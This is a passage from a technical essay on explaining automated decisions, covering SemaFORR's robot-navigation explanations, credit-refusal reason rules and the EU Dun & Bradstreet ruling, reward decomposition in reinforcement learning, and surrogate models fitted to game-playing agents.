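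The formula for G uses only the total, so it can't distinguish conflict from indifference. If all four Advisors had given a4 a strength of 5.5, they would have agreed perfectly, but the total would still be 22 and WHY would report conflicting reasons. If all four had given the chosen action a strength of 1, and the alternatives even less, G would be 0.18, which WHY translates as "I've got many reasons". A later paper, *Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model* (Epstein and Korpan, 2019), describes a G near 0.5 as a sign of disagreement or of no strong opinion, but keeps the formula.

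This affects how to read the results of the 2017 simulation, in which a robot travelled to 230 destinations on one 60-by-90-metre floor of a college building and made 107,902 decisions. The rules settled 22,982 of them and the Advisors' votes settled the other 84,920. Korpan and colleagues report that the Advisors disagreed on 67% of the votes, but they counted a disagreement whenever G was above 0.45, which happens whenever the chosen action's average strength is between about 3.4 and 6.6. In some of those votes, the Advisors may all have given the action middling support instead of disagreeing about it. WHY would have described the robot as "really" sure after 2.4% of the votes, "only somewhat" sure after 42.6% and "not" sure after the rest.

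The confidence measure also depends only on the strengths, so it shows how clearly an action won the vote but doesn't reflect whether similar moves have brought the robot to its target.

WHY took an average of 2.5 milliseconds per explanation, and 3.1 for decisions made by vote, so a robot could easily have an explanation ready at every step. For decisions made by vote, it produced 31,896 different answers to "why did you do that?" A readability formula rated its sentences at about an American sixth-grade level, but such formulas measure only the length of words and sentences, so the rating doesn't show whether the explanations are true or useful. Korpan and colleagues planned to test WHY on people but did not do so in this paper.

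### Checking the sentence against the sum

Because SemaFORR's weights are all equal, each strength is also a contribution. Anyone can therefore check WHY's sentence against the arithmetic. The table compares a4 with the runner-up, a3, and with the average of all four actions.

| Advisor | a4 minus a3 | a4 minus average | t-support for a4 | Place in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | +9 | +7 | 1.49 | Reason for |
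| ElbowRoom | +1 | +3.25 | 0.71 | None |
| Convey | −8 | −1.5 | −0.34 | None |
| Explorer | −1 | −3.5 | −0.78 | Reason against |
| Total | +1 | +5.25 | | |

The robot came within one point of choosing a3. Greedy put a4 ahead by 9 and Convey put it behind by 8, so the close choice was between getting nearer to the target and using a well-travelled area. The sentence omits Convey and mentions a drawback, revisiting ground the robot had already covered, that made a difference of one point.

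Most of the mismatch comes from subtracting the average strength, which is 3.5 for both Convey and Explorer. Convey's strength for a4 is only 2, but its strengths for a1 and a2 are no higher, so a4 looks nearly ordinary. Explorer's strength for a4 is 0, and its average is fairly high because its strength for a2 is 10. If someone wants to know why the robot preferred a4 to a typical action, Explorer is the bigger drawback, and WHY's sentence is a fair answer. But the sentence doesn't mention that comparison, so a companion who was expecting a3 would draw the wrong conclusion.

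Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem: it removes the size of an Advisor's preference. If one Advisor gives four actions strengths of 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, and another gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10, both have a t-support of exactly 1.5 for the last action. WHY would use the word "want" for both, even though the second Advisor's preference counts a hundred times as much in the sum. With four actions, 1.5 is the highest t-support possible, so the phrase "really want" can never appear.

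When only two actions remain after the vetoes, the published rules would produce a sentence with no reasons. Every Advisor that prefers one of the two, however strongly or weakly, has a t-support of 0.71 for that action and −0.71 for the other, and both values are in the range that WHY drops.

Korpan and colleagues had good reason to standardise the strengths. Greedy and ElbowRoom both gave a4 a 10, but ElbowRoom gave a2 and a3 almost as much, so it did less to make a4 win. Raw strengths would make the two look equally important. Subtracting each Advisor's average is enough to fix this, and gives Greedy +7 and ElbowRoom +3.25. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would make sense if the Advisors used different scales, but they all score from 0 to 10 and count equally in the vote.

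### What the "why not" answer recovers

WHY generates a separate answer when someone asks why the robot didn't do something else. It subtracts each Advisor's t-support for the alternative from its t-support for the chosen action, and mentions the Advisor only if the difference is above 1 or below −1. For a4 against a3, the differences are 1.92 for Greedy, 0.22 for ElbowRoom, −1.81 for Convey and −0.23 for Explorer. WHY would therefore answer that a3 had the advantage of a well-travelled area, but that the robot felt "slightly more" strongly about a4 because it leads closer to the target. This answer matches the sum, but the companion has to ask about a3 to get it, and the first sentence doesn't identify a3 as the runner-up.

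The answer is less accurate in the paper's example, which compares a4 with a2. WHY gives Explorer as the reason for a2 and Greedy as the reason for a4. In the sum, Greedy favours a4 by 9 and Explorer favours a2 by 10, so the robot would have taken a2 on those two factors alone. It took a4 because ElbowRoom and Convey each favoured a4 by 2, but WHY omits both as too small to mention. Someone who relied on the answer would wrongly think that getting closer to the target outweighed seeing somewhere new.

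Leaving out small contrasts is reasonable when there are 11 Advisors, but the program should check that the sum of the ones it keeps still favors the chosen action. For a4 against a3, Greedy's +9 and Convey's −8 pass this check. For a4 against a2, the program has to mention ElbowRoom or Convey as well as Greedy and Explorer, or at least say that smaller considerations decided the choice. Researchers have also developed methods for finding the smallest set of reasons sufficient to justify a choice.

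SemaFORR's successor kept the same rules for including Advisors. The 2019 version has 21 voting Advisors and several route planners, and one of its rules picks the next move whenever the robot can see the next point on its planned route. In simulation, the rules made about 64% of the decisions, so an explanation of the vote covered only about a third of them.

### When the robot has to guess the alternative

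The runner-up isn't always the alternative people care about. At any moment, SemaFORR chooses either among forward moves or among turns, so the runner-up may be a slightly shorter step in the same direction. But a companion who asks "why this way?" probably wants to hear about the route.

Korpan and Epstein, in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (2018), deal with this by assuming that the person has the shortest route in mind. Their program, Why-Plan, plans that route and the robot's, which is also meant to avoid crowds, then compares the two on length and on a measure that includes crowding. In their example, the robot's route was 9.6 units longer than the shortest one but did far better on the second measure. Why-Plan therefore produced an explanation that allowed for a "somewhat shorter" route but described the robot's as "a lot less crowded".

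This explanation contrasts two routes, and it is useful if the guess about what the person had in mind is right. Someone who was thinking of a better-lit route would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Korpan and Epstein also point out that the person may want the same thing as the robot but know less about the building. A person who hasn't seen the crowd needs to be told about it, and comparing aims wouldn't help.

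The 2019 version lets people ask what makes the robot's plan better than theirs, but it still relies on a guess about their aim. A building's information screen could avoid that guess by showing the routes the robot considered and letting the visitor tap one. The program would then subtract each factor's contribution to that route's score from its contribution to the score of the route the robot chose.

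### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders who use a traditional scorecard face the same choice of comparison. The scorecard adds up an applicant's points on several factors, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below a pass mark. US lenders have to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and says that part of its purpose is to prevent discrimination. If the reasons didn't have to be the real ones, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason instead.

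Regulation B puts the Act into practice. *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, accepts two methods for picking the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

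The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors, with a pass mark of 60, and refuses an applicant who scores 48.

| Factor and maximum points | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Contrast | Average of all applicants | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment record (50) | 24 | 30 | −6 | 42 | −18 |
| Existing debts (30) | 14 | 25 | −11 | 18 | −4 |
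| Years at address (20) | 10 | 7 | +3 | 12 | −2 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | −14 | 72 | −24 |

The applicant's biggest problem is debt when compared with people who just passed, but repayment record when compared with all applicants. In this example, people who just passed tended to have mediocre repayment records offset by low debts, while most other applicants had good records. A lender that gives only one reason could truthfully give either, and its choice would affect what the applicant thinks they need to fix.

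The comparison with people who barely passed is more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it shows how people with similar totals got accepted. The comparison with everyone shows how the applicant differs from the typical customer, who may have scored well above the cutoff. The lender doesn't have to say in the notice which comparison it used or how a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

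The commentary is stricter about which factors a lender may name. The lender must draw its reasons from factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If a rule refuses an applicant automatically, for instance because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. If an application has to pass a scorecard and then a person's review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. WHY handles SemaFORR's rules and votes in much the same way.

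These requirements are still in force. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about such notices, including one on decisions made by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 it amended other parts of Regulation B but did not change the rules on giving reasons or the commentary on them.

Lenders with more complicated models need a comparison too. A common method, Shapley values, starts from a reference applicant, replaces that person's data one factor at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. A factor's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order. In a plain weighted sum, the order makes no difference, so each factor's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that factor.

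Someone still has to choose the reference. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses an artificial accepted applicant with the 75th-percentile value for each factor. For one refused applicant, the age of the credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. The applicant's average balance also differed greatly from the reference, but this had much less effect on the model's output.

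*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants with passing scores instead. It tries two ways of selecting them and notes that the Shapley method gives no grounds for preferring either. It also groups related data into blocks, but the Shapley value for a block doesn't show which part of it caused a poor result. For revolving credit, such as credit cards, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and the applicant needs to know which.

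### Why a formula is not enough in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person can demand to know about an automated score in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

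The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it has to show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

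An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the firm to disclose much more, including the formula, the customer's value on every factor, the intervals within which different data get the same value, and other scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year. These details would help someone check the calculation, but most customers couldn't use them to understand the result. The ruling doesn't settle whether a short table like the parcel robot's would count as a complex formula. Such a table is probably easy to follow with three factors but much harder with fifty.

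The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This compares the customer's actual data with a changed version of it, not with other applicants' data, and is easy to compute for a weighted sum. The refused applicant in the table is 12 points short, so a repayment score of 36 instead of 24 would have been enough, and so would a debt score of 26 instead of 14. A perfect score for years at the address would have added only 10 points, which isn't enough by itself. The applicant still needs those points translated into something concrete, such as the amount of debt to pay off. The lender's formula may also give more points for changes that nobody can make quickly, such as a longer record of repayments.

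The case also shows how an explanation in terms of weights can mislead. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down because of the firm's assessment. The Court ruled that if the actual assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the firm has to explain the difference. The lesson for agent builders is to save the scores, weights and vetoes when the agent makes each decision, and to compute the contrasts from that record. An explanation computed later, with updated weights or new sensor readings, may describe a choice the agent never made.

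## Explaining a choice when the factors forecast future rewards

The parcel robot's scores describe each route at the moment of choice, so they leave out later consequences, such as the battery running flat after an hour. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to build an agent that takes such consequences into account. The designer defines a reward, a number that the agent receives after every step, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It compares actions by their Q-values, which are its forecasts of the total discounted reward that will follow each action.

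A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show why one action beats another. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named types, such as deliveries and collisions. For each type, the agent learns a separate forecast, called a component value, and it takes the action whose component values have the highest sum. Rewards often come in parts already. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

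### Why the component values add up

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each person who has to step aside. If it takes the atrium, the rest of its shift could go in two equally likely ways. It makes three deliveries while four people step aside, for 26 points, or two deliveries while one person steps aside, for 19. The average is 22.5. Averaging each type of reward separately gives 25 for deliveries and −2.5 for people stepping aside, which also add up to 22.5. The totals still match with discounting, because it shrinks every type of reward by the same proportion at each step.

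MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the general result. If the reward is a weighted sum of *n* types, then

Q(s, a) = w₁·Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙ·Qₙ(s, a)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the component value for type *i*. Each type can depend on the situation in any way, however complicated, as long as the types themselves are added.

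Forecasting also solves one problem with the robot's simpler scores. When the robot has 4% charge left, a long route puts the delivery at risk. An accurate forecast for deliveries is then lower, so nobody has to add a factor for the battery. But the equation takes the reward as given, so if adding the reward types misrepresents what people want, splitting the total into parts doesn't correct it.

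The equation also requires every component value to describe the same future behaviour. The most obvious way to learn component values breaks this condition.

### When each component plans for itself

In standard Q-learning, the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)

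where γ is the discount. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to each reward type separately. Each component value then forecasts what would happen if the agent cared only about that type from the next step on.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going to either goal has a total of 1. For staying, the first component value is 0.9, calculated as if the agent will go to goal 1 next, and the second is also 0.9, calculated as if it will go to goal 2. The total for staying is 1.8, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

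Van Seijen and colleagues knew that their method generally doesn't lead to the best behaviour, but they wanted faster learning. Their agent scored above human level at the video game Ms. Pac-Man, though an agent can play well even if its component values are poor forecasts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used the same method to produce explanations, after checking that the agent learned about as well as one without decomposition. That check doesn't show whether the component values match what the agent goes on to do.

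Juozapaitis and colleagues used the separate method to train an agent in Cliffworld, a small grid with a treasure worth 15, gold worth 10 and cliffs with a penalty of 10. The agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, but the agent's component values for every other action included both the treasure and some gold, as if it could still collect both. These values were wrong about the future, but they correctly explained the choice because the agent chose by their sum.

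### Making the components describe one agent

The repair is to choose the next action once, by the total, and use it to update every component. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues call drQ, the program first finds a⁺, the action in *s′* with the highest sum of component values. It then moves each component value Q꜀(s, a) towards

r꜀ + γ × Q꜀(s′, a⁺)

where r꜀ is the reward of that type. In the example with two goals, if a⁺ is going to goal 1, staying is worth 0.9 to the first component and nothing to the second. The total of 0.9 is less than 1, so the agent goes to a goal.

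Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted this rule from earlier work on teams of agents and were the first to prove that it works for reward types. The component values converge to those of the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. The proof is difficult because the target changes whenever a⁺ does, but after a finite number of updates the estimates settle enough for standard arguments to apply. The proof covers only agents that store a separate number for every state and action, which is impossible in large environments. For agents that use neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In Cliffworld, which is small enough to calculate the true component values, the network version of drQ had almost no error by the end of training, while the separate method had large errors.

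An earlier method, based on a rule called Sarsa, also makes the components share one next action. Sarsa is on-policy, so it updates each component's value using the action the agent actually takes next. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy, whereas running Q-learning separately for each component leads to worse overall behaviour. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used a Sarsa-style rule to produce explanations.

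During training, some of those actions are random so that the agent explores. Suppose it acts at random one time in ten, choosing among four directions, and its best route runs beside a cliff for five steps. It has a 2.5% chance of walking off at each step, or about 12% over the route. With a penalty of 10, and ignoring the discount, the "cliff" component value is about −1.2. When the random moves stop after training, the agent never walks off, so the true value is zero. Someone reading the explanation would wrongly think the agent had accepted a risk of walking off the cliff.

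Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration isn't a good solution, because comparing two actions also requires accurate values for the rejected action. The argument is sound, but the effect may be small in practice. In their Cliffworld test, the on-policy component values also ended up very close to the true ones.

### From a list of differences to a few reasons

Erwig and colleagues introduced the reward difference explanation, which is the set of contrasts between two actions' component values. For each reward type *c*,

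Δ꜀ = Q꜀(s, chosen action) − Q꜀(s, alternative)

Suppose a parcel robot trained in this way takes the atrium, and the differences from the corridor are as follows.

| Reward type | Atrium minus corridor | Part of the short explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | +40 | Yes, as a gain |
| People stepping aside | +25 | Yes, as a gain |
| Parcel damage | +10 | No |
| Late deliveries | −30 | Yes, as a loss |
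| Energy | −20 | Yes, as a loss |

The short version is the minimal sufficient explanation. Its first part is the smallest set of gains that together exceed all the losses. The losses total 50. The largest gain is only 40, but the two largest total 65, so the explanation can leave out parcel damage. Collisions and parcel damage wouldn't be enough together, because they total exactly 50.

Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second part, which shows why the explanation needs all of those gains. Removing the smaller of the two leaves 40 points. The second part is the smallest set of losses that total more than 40. Late deliveries account for only 30, so the set must also include energy.

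Programming the papers' formulas exactly as printed could cause two errors. Erwig and colleagues' formula compares the gains with the losses without removing the minus sign from the losses, so an empty list would pass in this example, because 0 is greater than −50. Juozapaitis and colleagues correctly use the size of the losses. They also say that both lists are empty when the chosen action is better on every type, but their formula would still select one gain, so a program needs a separate rule for that case.

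Erwig and colleagues tested an agent that collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike. The agent had nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single gain was enough to explain the agent's preference. But the length of an explanation depends on how finely the designer divides the reward. If the robot's designer split collisions into collisions with people and collisions with furniture, at +20 each, the explanation would need three gains instead of two, even though the robot would behave the same.

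### Checking the forecasts and acting on them

The environment supplies the true reward of every type, so an engineer can check each component value against the rewards that follow. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The forecast of the reward for a successful landing was wrong after touchdown. The simulator gave that reward only after many steps, during which nothing the agent could observe changed. Adding a timer to the agent's observations made the forecasts much more accurate.

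Some errors are obvious without any test. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw large positive forecasts for penalties, which can never be positive. They traced these to small positive values that the training software produced early on and later updates amplified. They would probably have missed this error if they had looked only at a single Q-value.

The differences can also show that an agent is doing well for unexpected reasons. In Lunar Lander, the designers had added small extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide the agent's learning. It earned them for behavior such as moving slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards determined almost everything their successful agents did, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

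A large component value doesn't necessarily affect the choice, because it may be nearly the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how far the agent's action would shift without it. In a simulation of a two-legged walker, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, which suggested that the agent was standing still to avoid falling. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, agents made significantly more forward progress early in training. Orgad and colleagues ask for this kind of practical use from interpretability research.

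Learning several forecasts is harder than learning one, but it doesn't have to make the agent perform worse. Across eight simulated tasks, a simple decomposed version of a standard algorithm did clearly worse than the original. After two changes to its training, the decomposed version did slightly better than the original overall, although its results varied more.

Changing the weights after training is less informative than it is for simple scores, because the component values forecast what happens if the agent keeps following its current policy. If the manager doubles the weight on late deliveries, the robot will also choose differently at later junctions, so the old forecasts no longer apply. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) lets analysts reweight forecasts of tactical events and see how the ranking of a player's options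 changes. Those forecasts assume that play continues as it did in the recorded matches, so the new ranking doesn't show what would happen if a team adopted the new priorities.

### What a bar doesn't show

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which tested such explanations on people, displays each component value, such as "ally damage" in a strategy game, as a bar. The name identifies the kind of reward, but a neural network produces the number. A bar of −30 could mean that the agent will certainly lose 30 points, or that it has a 30% chance of losing 100. The bar also doesn't show when the loss would come, which allies are in danger, or what in the scene led to the forecast.

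The network may also rely on something that a factor's name doesn't suggest. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent in a game with a limited number of rewards. The agent's forecast of total future reward depended partly on the items it was carrying, which was a sensible shortcut because they indicated how many rewards it had already collected. The forecast alone could not have revealed this dependence. In 89.1% of the pairs of games tested, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the forecast in both early and late scenes.

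Causal state distillation is meant to show which parts of a scene matter for each type of reward. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a separate mask for each type of reward to hide part of the network's input. The part left visible should be enough to predict that type of reward. It should also be as small as possible, overlap little with what the other masks leave visible, and exclude things that have no effect on the game, such as the score display.

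They tested this on two video games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. For an ordinary decomposed agent, a map of the pixels that influenced the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard, which is a result of the reward, not a cause of it. The new masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher instead. In this version, the program received only the total reward and learned how to split it, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which mask belonged to which type of reward.

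Lu and colleagues tested the masks by measuring how often the agent chose the same action from the masked scene as from the full one. In Gopher, it did so 84.6% of the time, with masks that kept only about a tenth of the input. In Ms. Pac-Man, the match rate was 65.8%, so the masks left out something that mattered in about a third of decisions. Dropping the requirements for small, separate masks raised the match rate to 88.2%, but those masks kept about 93% of the input and so explained very little. Lu and colleagues say the method has trouble when rewards depend on one another, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill.

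These masks also show what predicts the next reward, while a component value covers all future rewards. They help locate the cause of a reward but don't show which later events the agent expects.

### Forecasting when and what

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) instead split the forecast by time in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, one after another, or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the totals are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Component values would show that one route offers coins and the other treasure, but not that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. Their agent forecasts the reward at each of the next several steps, plus one figure for all later steps, and chooses the action with the highest sum. For long tasks,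 it can forecast blocks of steps instead.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) forecast the probability of named events at each future step. Their simulated taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and failed moves still use fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. The Q-value is the discounted sum of each event's probability times its reward, so these forecasts are a finer version of the same decomposition.

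The forecasts were accurate on average, but not always. For actions the taxi chose, the largest errors in an event's predicted probability were between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it rejected, the largest errors reached 0.78. A comparison between two actions relies on both forecasts, so a few of these explanations could be badly wrong. Ruggeri and colleagues trained the forecasts after the taxi had learned its policy, and the taxi doesn't use them to choose actions.

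*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes an earlier design in which the agent does choose by forecasts of named quantities, such as its future fuel use or change in altitude. A second network combines the forecasts, so the quantities don't have to be types of reward or add up to a total. A standard technique then calculates how much each forecast contributed to the preference for one action over another. But each pair of actions has its own set of weights, so nobody can read the agent's general priorities from a single list.

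The newest work, *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), makes decomposition easier to apply to agents that are already trained. A language model reads the code that computes the reward, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites it to report each part separately. Another model checks the new code. The program then simulates the future after an action and splits the expected reward by type and by time. This needs a good simulator but no retraining, and the agent still chooses with its original network. In tests on an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks, the system picked the right explanation tool for 96.7% of questions, though that figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

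## When the weighted sum only describes a neural network

Many agents run on neural networks that turn sensor readings or text directly into a choice, without computing a weighted sum. To get factors and weights for such an agent, an engineer can fit a surrogate weighted sum to a record of the network's choices or, if the agent is a language model, ask it what weights it uses. Weights obtained either way describe the agent but don't control it.

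Suppose the parcel robot runs on a network that takes the fastest route with a clearance of at least 0.2. An engineer records its choices for a month, during which no route's clearance falls below 0.2. A surrogate with all its weight on progress matches every recorded choice, so its fidelity is 100%. Then, during a fire drill, the corridor fills up and its clearance drops to 0.1. The surrogate picks the corridor but the robot takes the atrium, a difference the engineer could not have predicted from the recorded choices.

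The surrogate's weights would control the robot only if the engineer replaced the network with the surrogate, and the robot would then drive only as well as the surrogate does. How well a surrogate performs in an agent's place is a separate question from how closely it imitates the agent.

### Imitating agents that play games

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, looked at both. They trained agents on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. They also used Lunar Lander, where the agent can fire the left, main or right engine or do nothing. For each task they trained one agent with each of three standard reinforcement learning methods, called DQN, PPO and A2C. They then built the surrogates in four steps:

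1. Run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and record every situation it meets and the action it takes.
2. Reduce each situation to a short list of numbers. For the Atari games, an image network computes 16 numbers from the screen. Lunar Lander supplies eight physical measurements, such as height and speed.
3. Estimate how much each number influences the agent's choices, using Shapley values.
4. Fit a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to the whole record.

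The Shapley values are there to help people interpret the results and have no effect on the fitting.

Both regressions use weighted sums. Logistic regression computes a separate sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, much as the parcel robot does. But here the numbers describe the situation, which is the same whatever the agent does, so each action needs its own weights. Linear regression computes one sum, which is meant to equal the action's number. In Lunar Lander, 0 means do nothing, 1 is the left engine, 2 is the main engine and 3 is the right engine. The program rounds the sum to the nearest of these numbers.

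The table shows each surrogate's score when it played in place of the agent, as a percentage of the agent's own score.

| Task and training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
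| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action every time. The linear formula for the Ms. Pac-Man agent is "8", the number of that action, which has perfect fidelity but explains nothing about how the agent chooses. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the surrogate would score by always naming the agent's most common action.

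The percentages are negative because the surrogate crashed the lander and lost points. They look especially bad for A2C and DQN partly because those agents had lower scores, and a percentage of a small score exaggerates any difference.

### Why linear regression did so badly

Linear regression came last in every row, but this is not evidence against weighted sums in general, because logistic regression also uses them and beat the decision tree in three of the seven rows. Linear regression wrongly treats the actions' numbers as amounts. Suppose an agent fires the left engine (action 1) in half of a group of similar situations and the right engine (action 3) in the other half. The formula averages these to 2, the main engine, which the agent never used in those situations.

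The formula for the PPO lander shows the same problem. Its largest weights are on rotation and vertical speed:

action number = 1.81 − 0.03 × horizontal position − 0.58 × height − 0.68 × horizontal speed − 2.69 × vertical speed + 1.12 × angle + 4.57 × rotation − 0.54 × left leg down − 1.12 × right leg down

In one of the paper's examples, the lander is falling at 0.17 in the simulator's units. The sum is 2.02, which rounds to 2, so the formula picks the main engine, which slows the fall. If the lander were falling at 0.4 and nothing else changed, the sum would be 2.64. That rounds to 3, so the formula would fire the right engine instead, even though the lander would need the main engine more.

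The numbering of the actions can also hide a factor that matters. Vertical speed had more influence than any other measurement on all three landers, according to the Shapley values. But its weight in the linear formula for the DQN lander is only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for height, so someone who read the linear weights would conclude that the agent ignores how fast it is falling. In the logistic version, a faster fall counts in favour of the main engine, which is action 2, and against all the other actions. The linear formula has to represent both the move from 3 down to 2 and the moves from 0 or 1 up to 2 with a single weight, and these nearly cancel.

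Qian and colleagues recognise that predicting an action's number this way is ill-posed, and say it doesn't work with 18 actions. Linear regression is more suitable when an action really is an amount, such as how hard to accelerate.

### Readable measurements and unnamed ones

The logistic formulas for Lunar Lander can be used to contrast one action with another. In one example, the PPO lander's surrogate narrowly picks the left engine. The table compares that choice with the two other engines, using figures calculated from the published weights and measurements. The constant is a fixed number of points that each action gets in every situation.

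| Factor | Left minus main engine | Left minus right engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | +3.7 | −2.6 |
| Horizontal position | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| Height | +10.7 | +3.9 |
| Horizontal speed | −2.3 | −7.2 |
| Vertical speed | −15.7 | −0.9 |
| Angle | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rotation | +1.1 | +3.2 |
| Lead | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The lander was falling, which favoured the main engine by 15.7 points, but it was still high up, which reduced that advantage by 10.7 points. An engineer can compare this with what a sensible pilot would do. The table fully explains why the surrogate picked the left engine. It explains the original agent's choice only to the extent that the agent weighs the factors in the same way, and the table can't show whether it does.

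The Atari formulas have the same form, but their factors have no names. The linear formula for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man begins

action number = 5.68 + 0.76·x₁ + 0.56·x₂ − 0.17·x₄ − 0.42·x₆ + …

where each *x* is one of the 16 numbers that the image network produced. In the worked example, x₁₃ adds 3.4 and x₆ subtracts 3.7, and the total of 6.76 rounds to action 7. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but nobody can tell from it whether the agent was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope to use models that handle both images and text to produce features with meanings. As the earlier tests of learned factors showed, somebody would still have to check that the new names were accurate.

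A fluent explanation can make this gap harder to notice. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn the surrogates' calculations into sentences, one of which begins "The agent executed Action 7 because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold", although the threshold belongs to the decision tree and not to the agent. The text also calls the agent highly certain because 99.7% of the recorded situations that reach the same point in the tree led to action 7, but that figure measures how well the tree sorts the record, not how sure the agent was.

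### When fidelity and score disagree

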